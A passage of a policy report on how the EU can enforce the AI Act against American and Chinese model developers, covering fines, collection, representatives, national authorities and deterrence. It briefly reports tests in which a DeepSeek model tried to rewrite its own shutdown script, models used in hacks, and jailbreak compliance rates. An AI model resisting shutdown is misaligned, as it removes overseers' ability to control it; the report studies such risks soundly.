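Dependence can also be an argument for enforcement. If most European companies run on a few American models, a flaw in one of them could harm thousands of companies at once, and enforcement is the EU's only legal means of making the developer fix it. *L'omnibus numérique européen*, a report for the French Senate (Morin-Desailly and Daniel, 2026), starts from the dominance of American and Chinese companies and concludes that the EU must neither tremble nor compromise in applying its digital laws. Senators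 can recommend this more easily than commissioners can do it, because commissioners also have to negotiate the next tariff agreement.

### The Digital Omnibus and pressure within Europe

Many European governments have also pressed the Commission for less regulation. In November 2025 France and Germany called for a one-year delay to the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus shortly afterwards. The final version delays the start of these rules from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028.

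The evidence better supports the view that the Omnibus included a delay because the European standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready than the view of some critics that it was a surrender to big technology companies. Morin-Desailly and Daniel, who are critical of the Omnibus, accept that a delay was necessary. They still call it a partial failure of European decision-making, and warn against rewriting rules in a hurry under pressure from the large platforms' lobbyists.

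The Omnibus is poor evidence that the Commission wants to spare American AI developers. European companies had asked the Commission to pause the rules on general-purpose models as well, but the Omnibus left those rules on schedule and gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems. If the Commission had wanted an excuse to do nothing, it could have used the Omnibus to postpone its own powers, with European industry's support.

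The European Parliament has generally asked for firmer enforcement, but it doesn't fully trust the Commission to carry it out. *AI Act Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) describes widespread resistance among MEPs to the Commission's plan to centralise supervision in the AI Office, which some saw as a "power grab". Some MEPs proposed amendments to limit or even cancel the extra powers. Their suspicion is understandable if they expect the commissioners to trade enforcement for tariff relief, but limiting the Office's powers would not have made the commissioners more willing to sanction American companies.

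Parliament can't order the Commission to fine a company, but it can question commissioners in public, which makes it harder to drop a case quietly. It also has some influence over trade. HuffPost Greece reports that Parliament had safeguards added to the EU-US trade agreement in case Washington breaks its commitments. These give the EU a prepared response if the United States exceeds the tariff limit, so commissioners have a little less to fear from retaliation.

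### After the summer incidents and the US midterms

In September 2026 von der Leyen and her colleagues had reportedly not decided whether to regulate AI more firmly. In the following weeks the AI Office sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacks. Only the Commission's leaders could have stopped the AI Office, and they evidently did not. But sending questions risks little, and Washington did not react as it had to the Google fine.

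The Democrats' victory in the early November midterms encouraged the Commission, at least in public. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules for AI, though it would take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the same aim through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argues that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

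The campaign for global rules gives the commissioners a reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington. But it could also strengthen enforcement, because other governments would have little reason to take the EU's proposals seriously if it didn't enforce its own AI law. How the commissioners weigh these considerations may depend on how close an agreement seems, and the Commission has so far failed to win over Trump.

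The midterms did not remove the tariff threat. Section 301 gives the executive the power to impose tariffs, and Congress would probably need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to take that power back over a presidential veto. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027. If the Commission opens the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, as Bloomberg's sources expect, Trump will have the same power to retaliate as he had in July.

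## Enforcing against Chinese developers

The Commission could have trouble making Chinese developers pay fines, although the United States is very unlikely to raise tariffs to protect them. Some of these developers have no European subsidiary and earn little in Europe, and anyone can download their models and run them without the developer's help. DeepSeek might therefore be able to refuse to pay a fine without serious consequences, whereas OpenAI couldn't do so and keep its European business.

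China could also retaliate, and McNeil notes that the EU relies heavily on Chinese industrial goods and critical minerals. But the Commission fined Temu and AliExpress in 2026, so fear of retaliation is probably not the main obstacle to enforcement.

### A representative in the EU

Article 54, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an EU-based representative before placing a model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers the AI Office's questions alongside the provider or in its place. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the Office why.

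A provider's European representative gives the AI Office an address to write to and may warn it if the provider breaks the rules. But the Office can't collect a fine from the representative, because Article 101 allows fines on providers and doesn't mention their representatives.

Providers of open-source models don't need a representative if they meet the conditions for exemption from the documentation duties. One of those conditions is that the model doesn't carry systemic risk.

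DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, probably qualified for the exemption. DeepSeek reports that V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek could therefore offer V3 in Europe without a representative, although it still needed a copyright policy and would have to publish a summary of its training data.

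The exemption is less secure for newer models, which tend to use more computation. A provider also needs a representative if the Commission designates its model even though it falls below the threshold. The Commission can designate a model for its reach, among other grounds, and the Act presumes that reach once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That test suits hosted services better than downloadable models, because people can download a model from a public site without registering with its developer.

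The exemption also applies to each model separately. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models but not those of some of the largest, and releasing the open models doesn't exempt the closed ones.

### Who has complied so far

There is little public information on which Chinese providers have a representative under the AI Act. DeepSeek's February privacy policy (DeepSeek, 2026) names the firm Prighter as the company's representative under the GDPR, but doesn't mention the AI Act. Mätzler, who founded Prighter, doesn't name the model providers that the firm represents under the AI Act. DeepSeek may be one of them, but an appointment under the GDPR is legally separate from one under the AI Act.

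No Chinese developer was among the first signatories of the Code of Practice in 2025, and none is publicly known to have joined since. Chinese model developers also did not sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by August 2026. Zhang Ying (2026), writing on the Chinese site Huxiu, suggests they worry that Beijing may restrict the export of their weights if they commit themselves to the European market, and that they will face closer scrutiny in Europe if they stay away. This explanation of their motives is speculative but plausible.

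Some of the Asian companies that received the August requests for information may be Japanese or South Korean, so it isn't certain that any Chinese developer was among them. Mätzler infers from the requests that the Office now expects providers to have appointed a representative.

A Chinese company might also have trouble answering the Office's requests for information. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A developer could cite this law in good faith or use it as an excuse, and the Office would find it hard to tell which.

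On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. Liu's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) reports that the policy covers roughly the same four main risks as the Code. The AI Act may not deserve the credit, because ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy draws on a risk framework by two Chinese organisations, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Either way, the Office can now ask DeepSeek whether it follows its own policy.

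### Collecting the money

Suppose the Commission fines DeepSeek €10 million for failing to publish a training summary. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission can enforce that decision in any member state. A national authority checks only that the decision is authentic. Bailiffs can then seize what DeepSeek owns in that country, such as a bank balance, a trademark or money that a customer owes it.

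Bailiffs in the EU might not find much of DeepSeek's to seize. The company runs its service from Hangzhou and stores its users' data in China. Customers who reach its models through the API pay in advance, so they owe it little that a bailiff could intercept. To collect in China, the Commission would need a Chinese court's help. Courts in most countries refuse to collect another government's fines, and the EU has no treaty with China that would oblige a Chinese court to do so.

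A lack of money wouldn't stop DeepSeek from paying a fine. The company was raising at least $12 billion in October, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). Tencent, which is backing the round, has European assets that bailiffs could easily find, but an investor that doesn't control DeepSeek isn't liable for its fines.

An unpaid fine would still be a nuisance. DeepSeek couldn't safely open a Paris office or keep money in a European bank, and it would have to explain the debt to future shareholders. These problems would hardly matter to a company unless it hoped to grow in Europe.

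Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition to police forces, has resisted European fines for years. It built its database by copying billions of photos from the internet, including photos of Europeans. The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview hadn't complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of the almost €96 million total. The company said it had no office or customers in the EU, and its chief lawyer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable".

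The Dutch authority then said it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. The Commission can't take the Dutch approach, because Article 101 doesn't let it fine individuals.

Clearview had less to lose than DeepSeek does, because it wanted Europeans' photos but didn't need European customers. DeepSeek's chatbot has European users, and the Commission can threaten to cut off their access to it.

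### Restricting the service

The AI Act itself provides only part of what the Commission would need to cut off a developer that ignores it.

| Whom the Commission would approach | What it could do | Does the AI Act allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Request that it restrict or withdraw the model | Yes, under Article 93, but the developer has to carry it out |
| Companies that can block a website | Have them restrict access to a chatbot that poses a serious risk | Only through the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which covers AI systems |
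| App stores | Notify them that the app is illegal | No, but the DSA does |
| Cloud companies that host the model | Ask them to stop | No, unless the cloud company itself counts as the provider |
| European companies that build on the model | Enforce the rules on their own products | Yes |

Market surveillance law offers the most forceful route, but a narrow one. An authority can use it only against a serious risk and when nothing else works, and must normally first seek removal of the content or a warning to users. A missing training summary wouldn't qualify. Legislators wrote the power for dangerous goods sold in online shops, so a company would probably challenge its use against a chatbot.

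European authorities have already tried to restrict DeepSeek under data protection law. On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj 2026), DeepSeek replied the next day that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, had no plans to enter the Italian market, and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that people in Italy could still use the website, and on 30 January it prohibited DeepSeek from processing their data.

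The order was still in force a year later. In 2023 the Garante had imposed a similar ban on ChatGPT under the same law. OpenAI wanted to operate in Italy, so it made enough changes to get the ban lifted within weeks.

The Berlin data protection commissioner tried to get DeepSeek's app removed from the German app stores. On 6 May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to remove it voluntarily or make its data handling lawful. DeepSeek did neither. On 27 June she notified Apple and Google under the DSA that the app was illegal content. The two companies had to consider the notices but didn't have to agree with them, and they left the app in their stores.

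Apple and Google had some reason to hesitate before removing DeepSeek's app. The Berlin commissioner objected to transfers of data to China, but Christakis argues in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that the GDPR's rules on transfers don't apply when a foreign company collects data directly from its users. The Commission would be in a stronger position if it had first issued a formal decision ordering DeepSeek to withdraw a model. It also supervises both app stores under the DSA, so Apple and Google would take a greater risk by ignoring it than by ignoring the commissioner. Removing the app would still leave DeepSeek's website and API available.

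South Korea secured much more compliance from DeepSeek than Italy or Berlin did. Its data protection authority found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to other companies without users' consent. DeepSeek suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025, appointed a local representative, stopped the transfers and rewrote its privacy policy. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

DeepSeek had no registered representative in South Korea at first, so the authority had no obvious advantage in collecting a fine. Christakis and Raj attribute the authority's success partly to its reputation. It had previously ordered companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully collected data. It also negotiated for weeks, while the Garante imposed its ban within two days of asking its first questions. The Commission's preference for dialogue might therefore suit DeepSeek better than an early ban, as long as the company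 believes something worse will follow.

DeepSeek has responded to some European authorities. According to Christakis, it appointed its GDPR representative in late May 2025, after the Greek authority took action. In January 2026 Italy's competition authority closed a case about how the chatbot warns users of false answers, after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. Both demands were cheap to meet. DeepSeek has not moved its European users' data out of China, which would cost much more. Proper safety testing would probably also be expensive.

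### Copies that are already in Europe

None of these restrictions applies to a copy that a company has downloaded. A bank in Milan can run DeepSeek's model on its own servers without contacting DeepSeek, and a withdrawal request addressed to DeepSeek doesn't oblige the bank to delete its copy.

Removing the developer's service can even leave the less safe version in use. In tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of runs with DeepSeek's safeguards and 40% without them, ChinaTechNews reports. The safeguards run on DeepSeek's servers, so people who download the model don't get them. DeepSeek acknowledges this problem in its new policy, which requires tests without the safeguards before it releases any weights.

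The Commission would also struggle to find out who uses these models. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. There is no reason to think this use is easier to track in Europe.

Regulating the European companies that build on Chinese models may be the better option. Siemens, for example, has integrated Alibaba's Qwen into its industrial software, according to Zhang. Siemens has to follow the AI Act's rules for its own products, and the Commission and national authorities can enforce those rules more easily because the company is based in the EU.

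European companies can take on the model developer's duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if it retrains the original with more than a third of the computation used to train it. The guidelines also treat a European company as a model's provider if it builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU when the developer has clearly excluded the EU, as Tencent has done in licences for its Hunyuan models.

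A Chinese developer that leaves the European market can pass its duties to its customers there. This would be an effective deterrent, because those customers have assets in Europe. It would also be harsh, because a small Estonian company can't document how a developer in Hangzhou trained its model. For many companies, the rule would amount to a ban on the model. The rule doesn't help against a developer such as DeepSeek, which keeps its website open to Europeans and so hasn't clearly excluded the EU.

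### Alibaba is not DeepSeek

Sanctions are more credible against some Chinese developers than others. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is Chinese, but TikTok runs its European business through an Irish company with staff, offices and large advertising revenue. The Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €345 million in 2023 over its treatment of children's data and €530 million in 2025 over transfers of data to China. TikTok has appealed and may not pay for years, but it can't expect to keep its Irish business if it leaves a final fine unpaid.

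TikTok has also made concessions without being fined. In April 2024 the Commission opened a DSA case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later. In August it made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU.

Alibaba is more like TikTok than like DeepSeek because it sells to Europeans through AliExpress, runs cloud data centres in Frankfurt, and has corporate customers such as Siemens. Its revenue was about $137 billion in the year to March 2025, so a 3% fine would be roughly $4 billion. Alibaba therefore has good reason to take a request from the AI Office about Qwen seriously.

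Collecting from Alibaba would still depend on which company the Commission fined. If it fined only the Chinese subsidiary that develops Qwen, bailiffs couldn't simply seize money from AliExpress's European accounts, because those belong to a different company. In competition law, the Commission avoids this problem by holding parent companies liable for subsidiaries they control. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions only the "provider", so Alibaba could dispute whether the Commission can do the same under that Act.

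Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, has far less European business to lose. DeepSeek now has a large company's money but still has few ties to Europe. That could change, because its new policy requires separate approval for releasing weights and sets the strictest conditions for its most capable models. If DeepSeek offers its best model only as a hosted service, Europeans will have to get it from DeepSeek, and the Commission will have more leverage over the company. A Chinese ban on exporting weights would have the same effect.

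### Is it fair to sanction only the companies within reach?

An American developer could reasonably complain about this. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional American company, spends three months testing a model while a Chinese laboratory publishes a similar one untested. If the Commission then fines Larkfield because its tests were too weak and can't collect anything from the laboratory, only the company that tested its model pays. CSIS's *DeepSeek* reports a related worry among EU officials in early 2025, that DeepSeek's success might tempt other companies to cut corners on safety.

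The laboratory's model may also be less safe. Christakis cites an evaluation published in October 2025 by the US government's testing centre, which ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers. When testers used well-known tricks to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's models complied with 94% to 100% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models.

The complaint wouldn't help Larkfield in court, because under EU law a company can't escape a penalty by showing that someone else broke the same rule and went unpunished. It deserves more attention as a policy argument, but for now there are two good replies to it.

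First, the most capable models are still American, and the best Chinese open models are some months behind. If the worst risks come with the newest capabilities, they will appear first at companies the Commission can reach. The models that did the hacking in July, for example, were OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Second, enforcement is unlikely to drive customers to Chinese models. Zhang reports that the company Lindy cut its running costs by about 95% when it moved from Claude to DeepSeek, and that Floxy, an Estonian company, saved about 92% by switching to DeepSeek. If an American model already costs more than ten times as much to run, adding a few per cent more for better safety testing will change few customers' minds. Christakis and Raj even see the opposite effect, with European action against DeepSeek leaving more room for American companies.

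The first reply gets weaker as the gap closes. If anyone can download a model as dangerous as Larkfield's, requiring Larkfield to guard its weights protects people much less than before. That would be a reason to change this duty, but not every duty. Larkfield would still have to stop its own agents from breaking into a hospital, regardless of what a laboratory in Hangzhou has published.

The Commission can't enforce equally against American and Chinese developers, but it can treat them equally in the steps it controls. It could send Chinese developers the same questions with the same deadlines, and say publicly when one of them doesn't answer. This would take little effort and would weaken the American charge of discrimination. Since the Commission hasn't named the recipients of the August requests, Washington can't tell whether it has already started doing this.

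## What national authorities can add

Only the Commission can fine OpenAI or DeepSeek for breaking the AI Act's rules on models. But national authorities supervise most of the products that European companies build on those models, and they enforce other laws against the same developers, above all the GDPR.

### Who supervises what

The Digital Omnibus changed how supervision is divided between the AI Office and national authorities. As amended, the European Commission's *Article 75* makes the Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group. The Office also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine under the DSA, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

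| What | Example | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | Larkfield's model | AI Office |
| A system on the company's own model | Larkfield's chatbot | AI Office |
| A system within a very large platform or search engine | A shopping assistant in a huge online marketplace | AI Office |
| A system on another company's model | A German firm's recruitment tool that runs on Larkfield's model | National authority |
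| Another company's use of a system | An employer that ranks applicants with Larkfield's chatbot | National authority |

The European Parliament and Council justified this mainly on grounds of coherence, since the Commission already supervised the models. Because the rule covers whole corporate groups, a developer can't escape the Office's supervision by assigning its chatbot to a sister company. But national authorities still supervise a developer's own product if, for example, it is part of a medical device or a toy, helps run a power grid, or assists a judge.

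### When a fault in an American model shows up in a European product

Suppose a company in Leipzig sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and the tool runs on a model from Larkfield, the fictional American developer. In spring 2028 a rejected applicant finds that it marks down people who took parental leave. Nothing in the Leipzig company's own code explains this, so the fault probably lies in the model. The case might proceed like this:

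1. The applicant complains to Germany's Federal Network Agency, which can demand the Leipzig company's documentation, data sets and source code.
2. The company cooperates, but it knows only what Larkfield tells its customers about the model. The agency asks Larkfield for more and gets nowhere.
3. The agency sends the AI Office a reasoned request. It has to show that it made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.
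4. The agency decides whether the tool breaks the law. If it does, the agency can fine the Leipzig company and make it correct the tool.

The case could stall at the third step. The AI Office may never have asked Larkfield about parental leave, and 30 days is little time to question an American company and check its answer.

A bigger problem is that Larkfield may not have broken the AI Act. Articles 53 and 55 don't require a model to treat job applicants fairly, and errors in one recruitment tool would hardly count as a systemic risk at Union level. The Office would have a case if Larkfield had known about the fault and left it out of the information it must give customers. Otherwise the Leipzig company could pay for a fault it didn't create, while Larkfield would at most lose a customer.

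The agency could still ask the Commission to use its powers over the model, but the Act sets no deadline for an answer. The Act does set a four-month deadline for requests about products. If Larkfield sold the recruitment tool itself, the agency could send such a request through Germany's single point of contact, which handles these requests for the whole country. The AI Office would then have to say within four months whether it would act and, if not, why.

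I set the example in 2028 because the duties for recruitment tools and similar high-risk systems don't start until 2 December 2027. The 30-day procedure covers only high-risk systems, so it is little use before then. National authorities can already enforce the transparency rules and the bans on certain practices, including the new ban on systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If a photo app in Lisbon used Larkfield's model to make such images, Portugal could act against the app. But as of June 2026, Portugal had only announced which authority would do this.

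### How many countries are ready

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, and most missed the deadline. In March 2026 Marcelin found that the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 single points of contact. The list, in *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marked three of the eight as still awaiting final national approval.

In a fuller count published on 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that nine countries had designated both authorities the Act requires, one to police the market and one to approve the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Twelve had partly completed the designations. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither authority. According to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*, Germany's law took effect on 29 July. That probably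 raised the number of countries with both authorities to ten.

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a later survey, looks more encouraging. It counted 72 bodies in 30 countries, 41 of them market surveillance authorities. But it seems to use a looser standard, since it describes Austria and Belgium as having a central authority, and neither had formally appointed one in June. It also found that two thirds of the countries spread the work over several bodies, including Ireland, which uses 15.

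Even in a country that looks ready, it can be unclear who is in charge. The Future of Life Institute lists Denmark as having designated all the required authorities, under a law in force since August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet named its national supervisor. The Danish law may cover only the parts of the Act that applied in 2025.

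These delays matter for American developers too. A national authority has to send its request about a developer's own products through its country's single point of contact, so a country without one can't properly use the procedure. The European Commission can take late countries to court, but in its August notice it said only that enforcement would depend on them.

Governments have published very little about staff or budgets for this work. The Commission estimated 117 national posts for the systems that the Omnibus gave to the AI Office, or about four people per country. Data protection authorities also give an indication, since several countries are using them for the AI Act. Ireland's authority has 175 staff, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Portugal's opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines totalling €47,000.

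### The Italian fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has pushed American chatbot makers harder than any other national body has. In 2025 it fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. Its best-known case is against OpenAI.

The Garante kept investigating OpenAI after temporarily banning ChatGPT in 2023. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had failed to report a data breach properly, and had no system for checking users' ages.

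The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without examining any of these findings, ruling that the Garante had lost the right to decide the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in an EU country answers mainly to that country's authority. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base. The Garante had opened formal proceedings three weeks earlier and didn't finish them until nine months later.

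The Garante argued that the change didn't matter, because OpenAI had committed the breaches before it had a European base. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, if the lead authority changes before the old one adopts its final decision, the case moves to the new one.

Other authorities had already sent their files to Ireland. In March 2026, the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* noted that the Italian decision had been the only final one in Europe about ChatGPT's launch, although authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also investigated. The Garante could still appeal, but more than three years after the launch, no GDPR fine for it was in place.

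OpenAI couldn't use this defence against a Commission fine over a model, because the Commission is the only enforcer for models, regardless of where OpenAI has its offices. The exceptions in Article 75 leave more room for argument over products. If Larkfield put its chatbot in a talking doll, it could dispute which authority was competent before any authority examined what the doll said to children.

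A Luxembourg court's decision from the same month is a more direct warning to the Commission. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but it annulled the company's €746 million GDPR fine because the authority hadn't properly assessed Amazon's fault or whether the fine was proportionate. The Commission also has to prove intent or negligence under the AI Act. If it proves that Larkfield's security was inadequate but says too little about negligence, a court could annul its fine too.

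### Results without a fine

National authorities have won more concessions from developers by halting their activities than by fining them. Within weeks of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced age checks.

Ireland's data protection authority has had similar results. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical safeguards. In August 2024 the authority asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on European users' posts, and by September X had agreed to stop permanently.

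OpenAI, Meta and X had many European users and could comply fairly cheaply. The Garante's order against DeepSeek achieved less, because DeepSeek had little to lose in Italy. These cases also concerned personal data, and a data protection authority can't easily use the GDPR to make a developer test whether its model could help someone build biological weapons.

The AI Office's closest equivalent to the Italian ban would be an interim measure that keeps a model off the market. The Irish and Italian cases suggest that the threat of such a measure could get a developer to act sooner than the prospect of a fine in three years. However, the legal basis for interim measures is open to challenge, so the Office would be wise to save that threat for a serious case.

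National technical bodies can also help by testing models. France launched INESIA, its institute for evaluating AI and studying its security, in early 2025. It cannot impose penalties and is not a separate legal body. It coordinates the work of the French cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government team of data scientists. INESIA can test a downloadable model without asking its developer, which is especially useful for Chinese models. To test a closed American model, it needs the developer's consent or an arrangement with the Commission. French experts could still repeat a developer's published tests and tell the AI Office which results look wrong.

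### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026).

The designation hardly changes who supervises ChatGPT under the AI Act, because the AI Office was already responsible for it as a product that OpenAI builds on its own model. But it gives the Commission a second law to use against OpenAI, with a maximum fine twice as high and a larger enforcement team. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the main new duties. OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks of its service, submit to independent audits, give approved researchers access to data, and publish a record of the advertisements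 it shows.

The audits and research address a weakness of the AI Act, which leaves the Commission dependent on what developers say about themselves. But the first platforms under the DSA published their audit reports about 15 months after their duties began, so OpenAI's may not appear until spring 2028.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission counted 159.1 million users of the search function, but many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If OpenAI disagrees, the Court may have to decide.

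According to the Omnibus's recitals, the Commission may use information from a DSA case to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. OpenAI would have little reason to agree. Without its consent, the Commission could still read the published audit reports or ask for the same documents again under Article 91. Under the recitals, the Commission should also take earlier fines for the same conduct into account, so OpenAI wouldn't simply face the two maximum fines added together.

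The two laws also cover different dangers. The DSA is well suited to a chatbot that misleads voters or harms a teenager's mental health, but it barely covers the theft of a model's weights or agents that break into Hugging Face. So the designation makes sanctions against OpenAI more credible for harm to users and the public, but not for most of the risks that the AI safety unit monitors.

### Central supervision without a second opinion

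Supporters of central supervision can point to the GDPR's enforcement record. PPC Land reports that only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, and the privacy group noyb says Ireland's authority has collected 0.6% of the fines it imposed on large companies. These figures may overstate how weak enforcement is, because many GDPR cases are minor complaints and many of the Irish fines are under appeal. Even so, 27 national authorities with about four AI specialists each could not supervise OpenAI.

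Requests from national authorities could also overwhelm the small AI Office. If every member state sent one request a month about a developer's products, the Office would owe 324 reasoned replies a year, or more than six a week. Member states have been slow to designate their authorities, which is preventing this for now.

The Omnibus provides some relief by having independent certification bodies test high-risk systems before release, at the developer's expense. Its recitals also call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leave the funding to the EU's budget negotiations.

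I think central supervision is right for models, even with a small Office, but it removes a safeguard that the GDPR has, which is that other national authorities can overrule the lead one. They overruled Ireland's authority on Meta's data transfers and on WhatsApp, where they forced it to raise a proposed fine to €225 million. They cannot overrule the Commission under the AI Act, because the AI Board only advises and coordinates. If the Commission decides to leave an American developer alone, a national authority that disagrees can only send a request and wait for a response.

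Legislators could help with a small amendment extending the four-month deadline from products to models. The Commission could still refuse to act, but it would have to give the national authority its reasons instead of simply not replying.

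## Whether the penalties outweigh the gain from not complying

The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about 11 days of revenue. Small providers face a ceiling of €15 million instead. Whether such a fine deters a developer depends on how likely it seems, how long it takes to be imposed, and how much the company gains by breaking the rules.

### Adding delay to the formula

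The formula in the first section, *p* × *F* > *G*, leaves out time. A developer that skips its safety tests gains at once and pays years later, and it can use the money in between. Allowing for this, a company that cares only about money complies when

*p* × *F* / (1 + *r*)^*t* > *G*.

As before, *p* is the company's estimate of the chance of an effective penalty, *F* is what the penalty costs (for now, just the fine), and *G* is the gain, such as saved testing costs and extra profit from an earlier release. The new terms are *t*, the number of years between the gain and the penalty, and *r*, the annual return the company could earn on the money.

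If a fine arrives three years after the breach and the company can earn 10% a year on its money, each dollar of the fine costs it about 75 cents when it breaks the rule. Dividing the gain from the breach by this reduced fine gives the break-even probability of being fined. If the company thinks a fine is less likely than that, it expects to gain by breaking the rule.

### Four companies

Alphabet's turnover was $403 billion in 2025. OpenAI's was $13.07 billion, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts its current sales at about $50 billion a year. Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year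 earlier. If the second half only matches the first, its turnover for the year will be $32.6 billion. The fourth company is an imaginary laboratory with a turnover of €20 million.

Suppose skipping tests and releasing a model a month early could gain each of the three large companies $200 million and the laboratory €1 million. These figures are invented, because nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

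| Company | Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Break-even probability at the maximum fine | Break-even probability at a tenth of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $403 billion | $12.1 billion | 2% | 22% |
| OpenAI, on its 2025 turnover | $13.07 billion | $392 million | 68% | Fine too small to deter |
| OpenAI, at its current rate | $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 18% | Fine too small to deter |
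| Anthropic, 2026 estimate | $32.6 billion | $978 million | 27% | Fine too small to deter |
| Small laboratory | €20 million | €15 million | 9% | 89% |

The last column is more realistic, but even it may overstate the fines, since the recent EU fines on Apple, Meta and Google were all less than a tenth of the maximum. At that level, OpenAI and Anthropic would gain more from not complying than they would pay in fines, even if they were certain to be fined.

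The same gain produces such different results because Alphabet's fine depends on its whole turnover, most of which comes from advertising. For a breach involving Gemini, Alphabet could be fined up to 3% of all its revenue, including revenue from search. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from their models, so their fines are much smaller relative to what an early release might bring in.

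In the first section's example, *p* was one eighth (12.5%). At that probability, the maximum fine would deter Alphabet and the small laboratory but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A tenth of the maximum would deter none of them.

The maximum fine would be three quarters of the laboratory's annual turnover. The Commission would find it hard to call that proportionate unless the breach were very serious, so the laboratory can probably expect a much smaller fine.

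### How far to trust these numbers

The results depend heavily on how much a company gains by not complying. If OpenAI saved only $20 million by testing less, an 18% chance of being fined a tenth of the maximum, based on its current rate of sales, would be enough to deter it. Fines can therefore deter ordinary cost-cutting even if they can't deter a company that thinks a month's lead is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

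They also depend on how heavily the company discounts future costs. Investors in risky young companies may want returns of 30% a year instead of 10%. At a 30% discount rate, even a $392 million fine that is certain to arrive in three years costs OpenAI only $178 million in today's money, less than the assumed gain.

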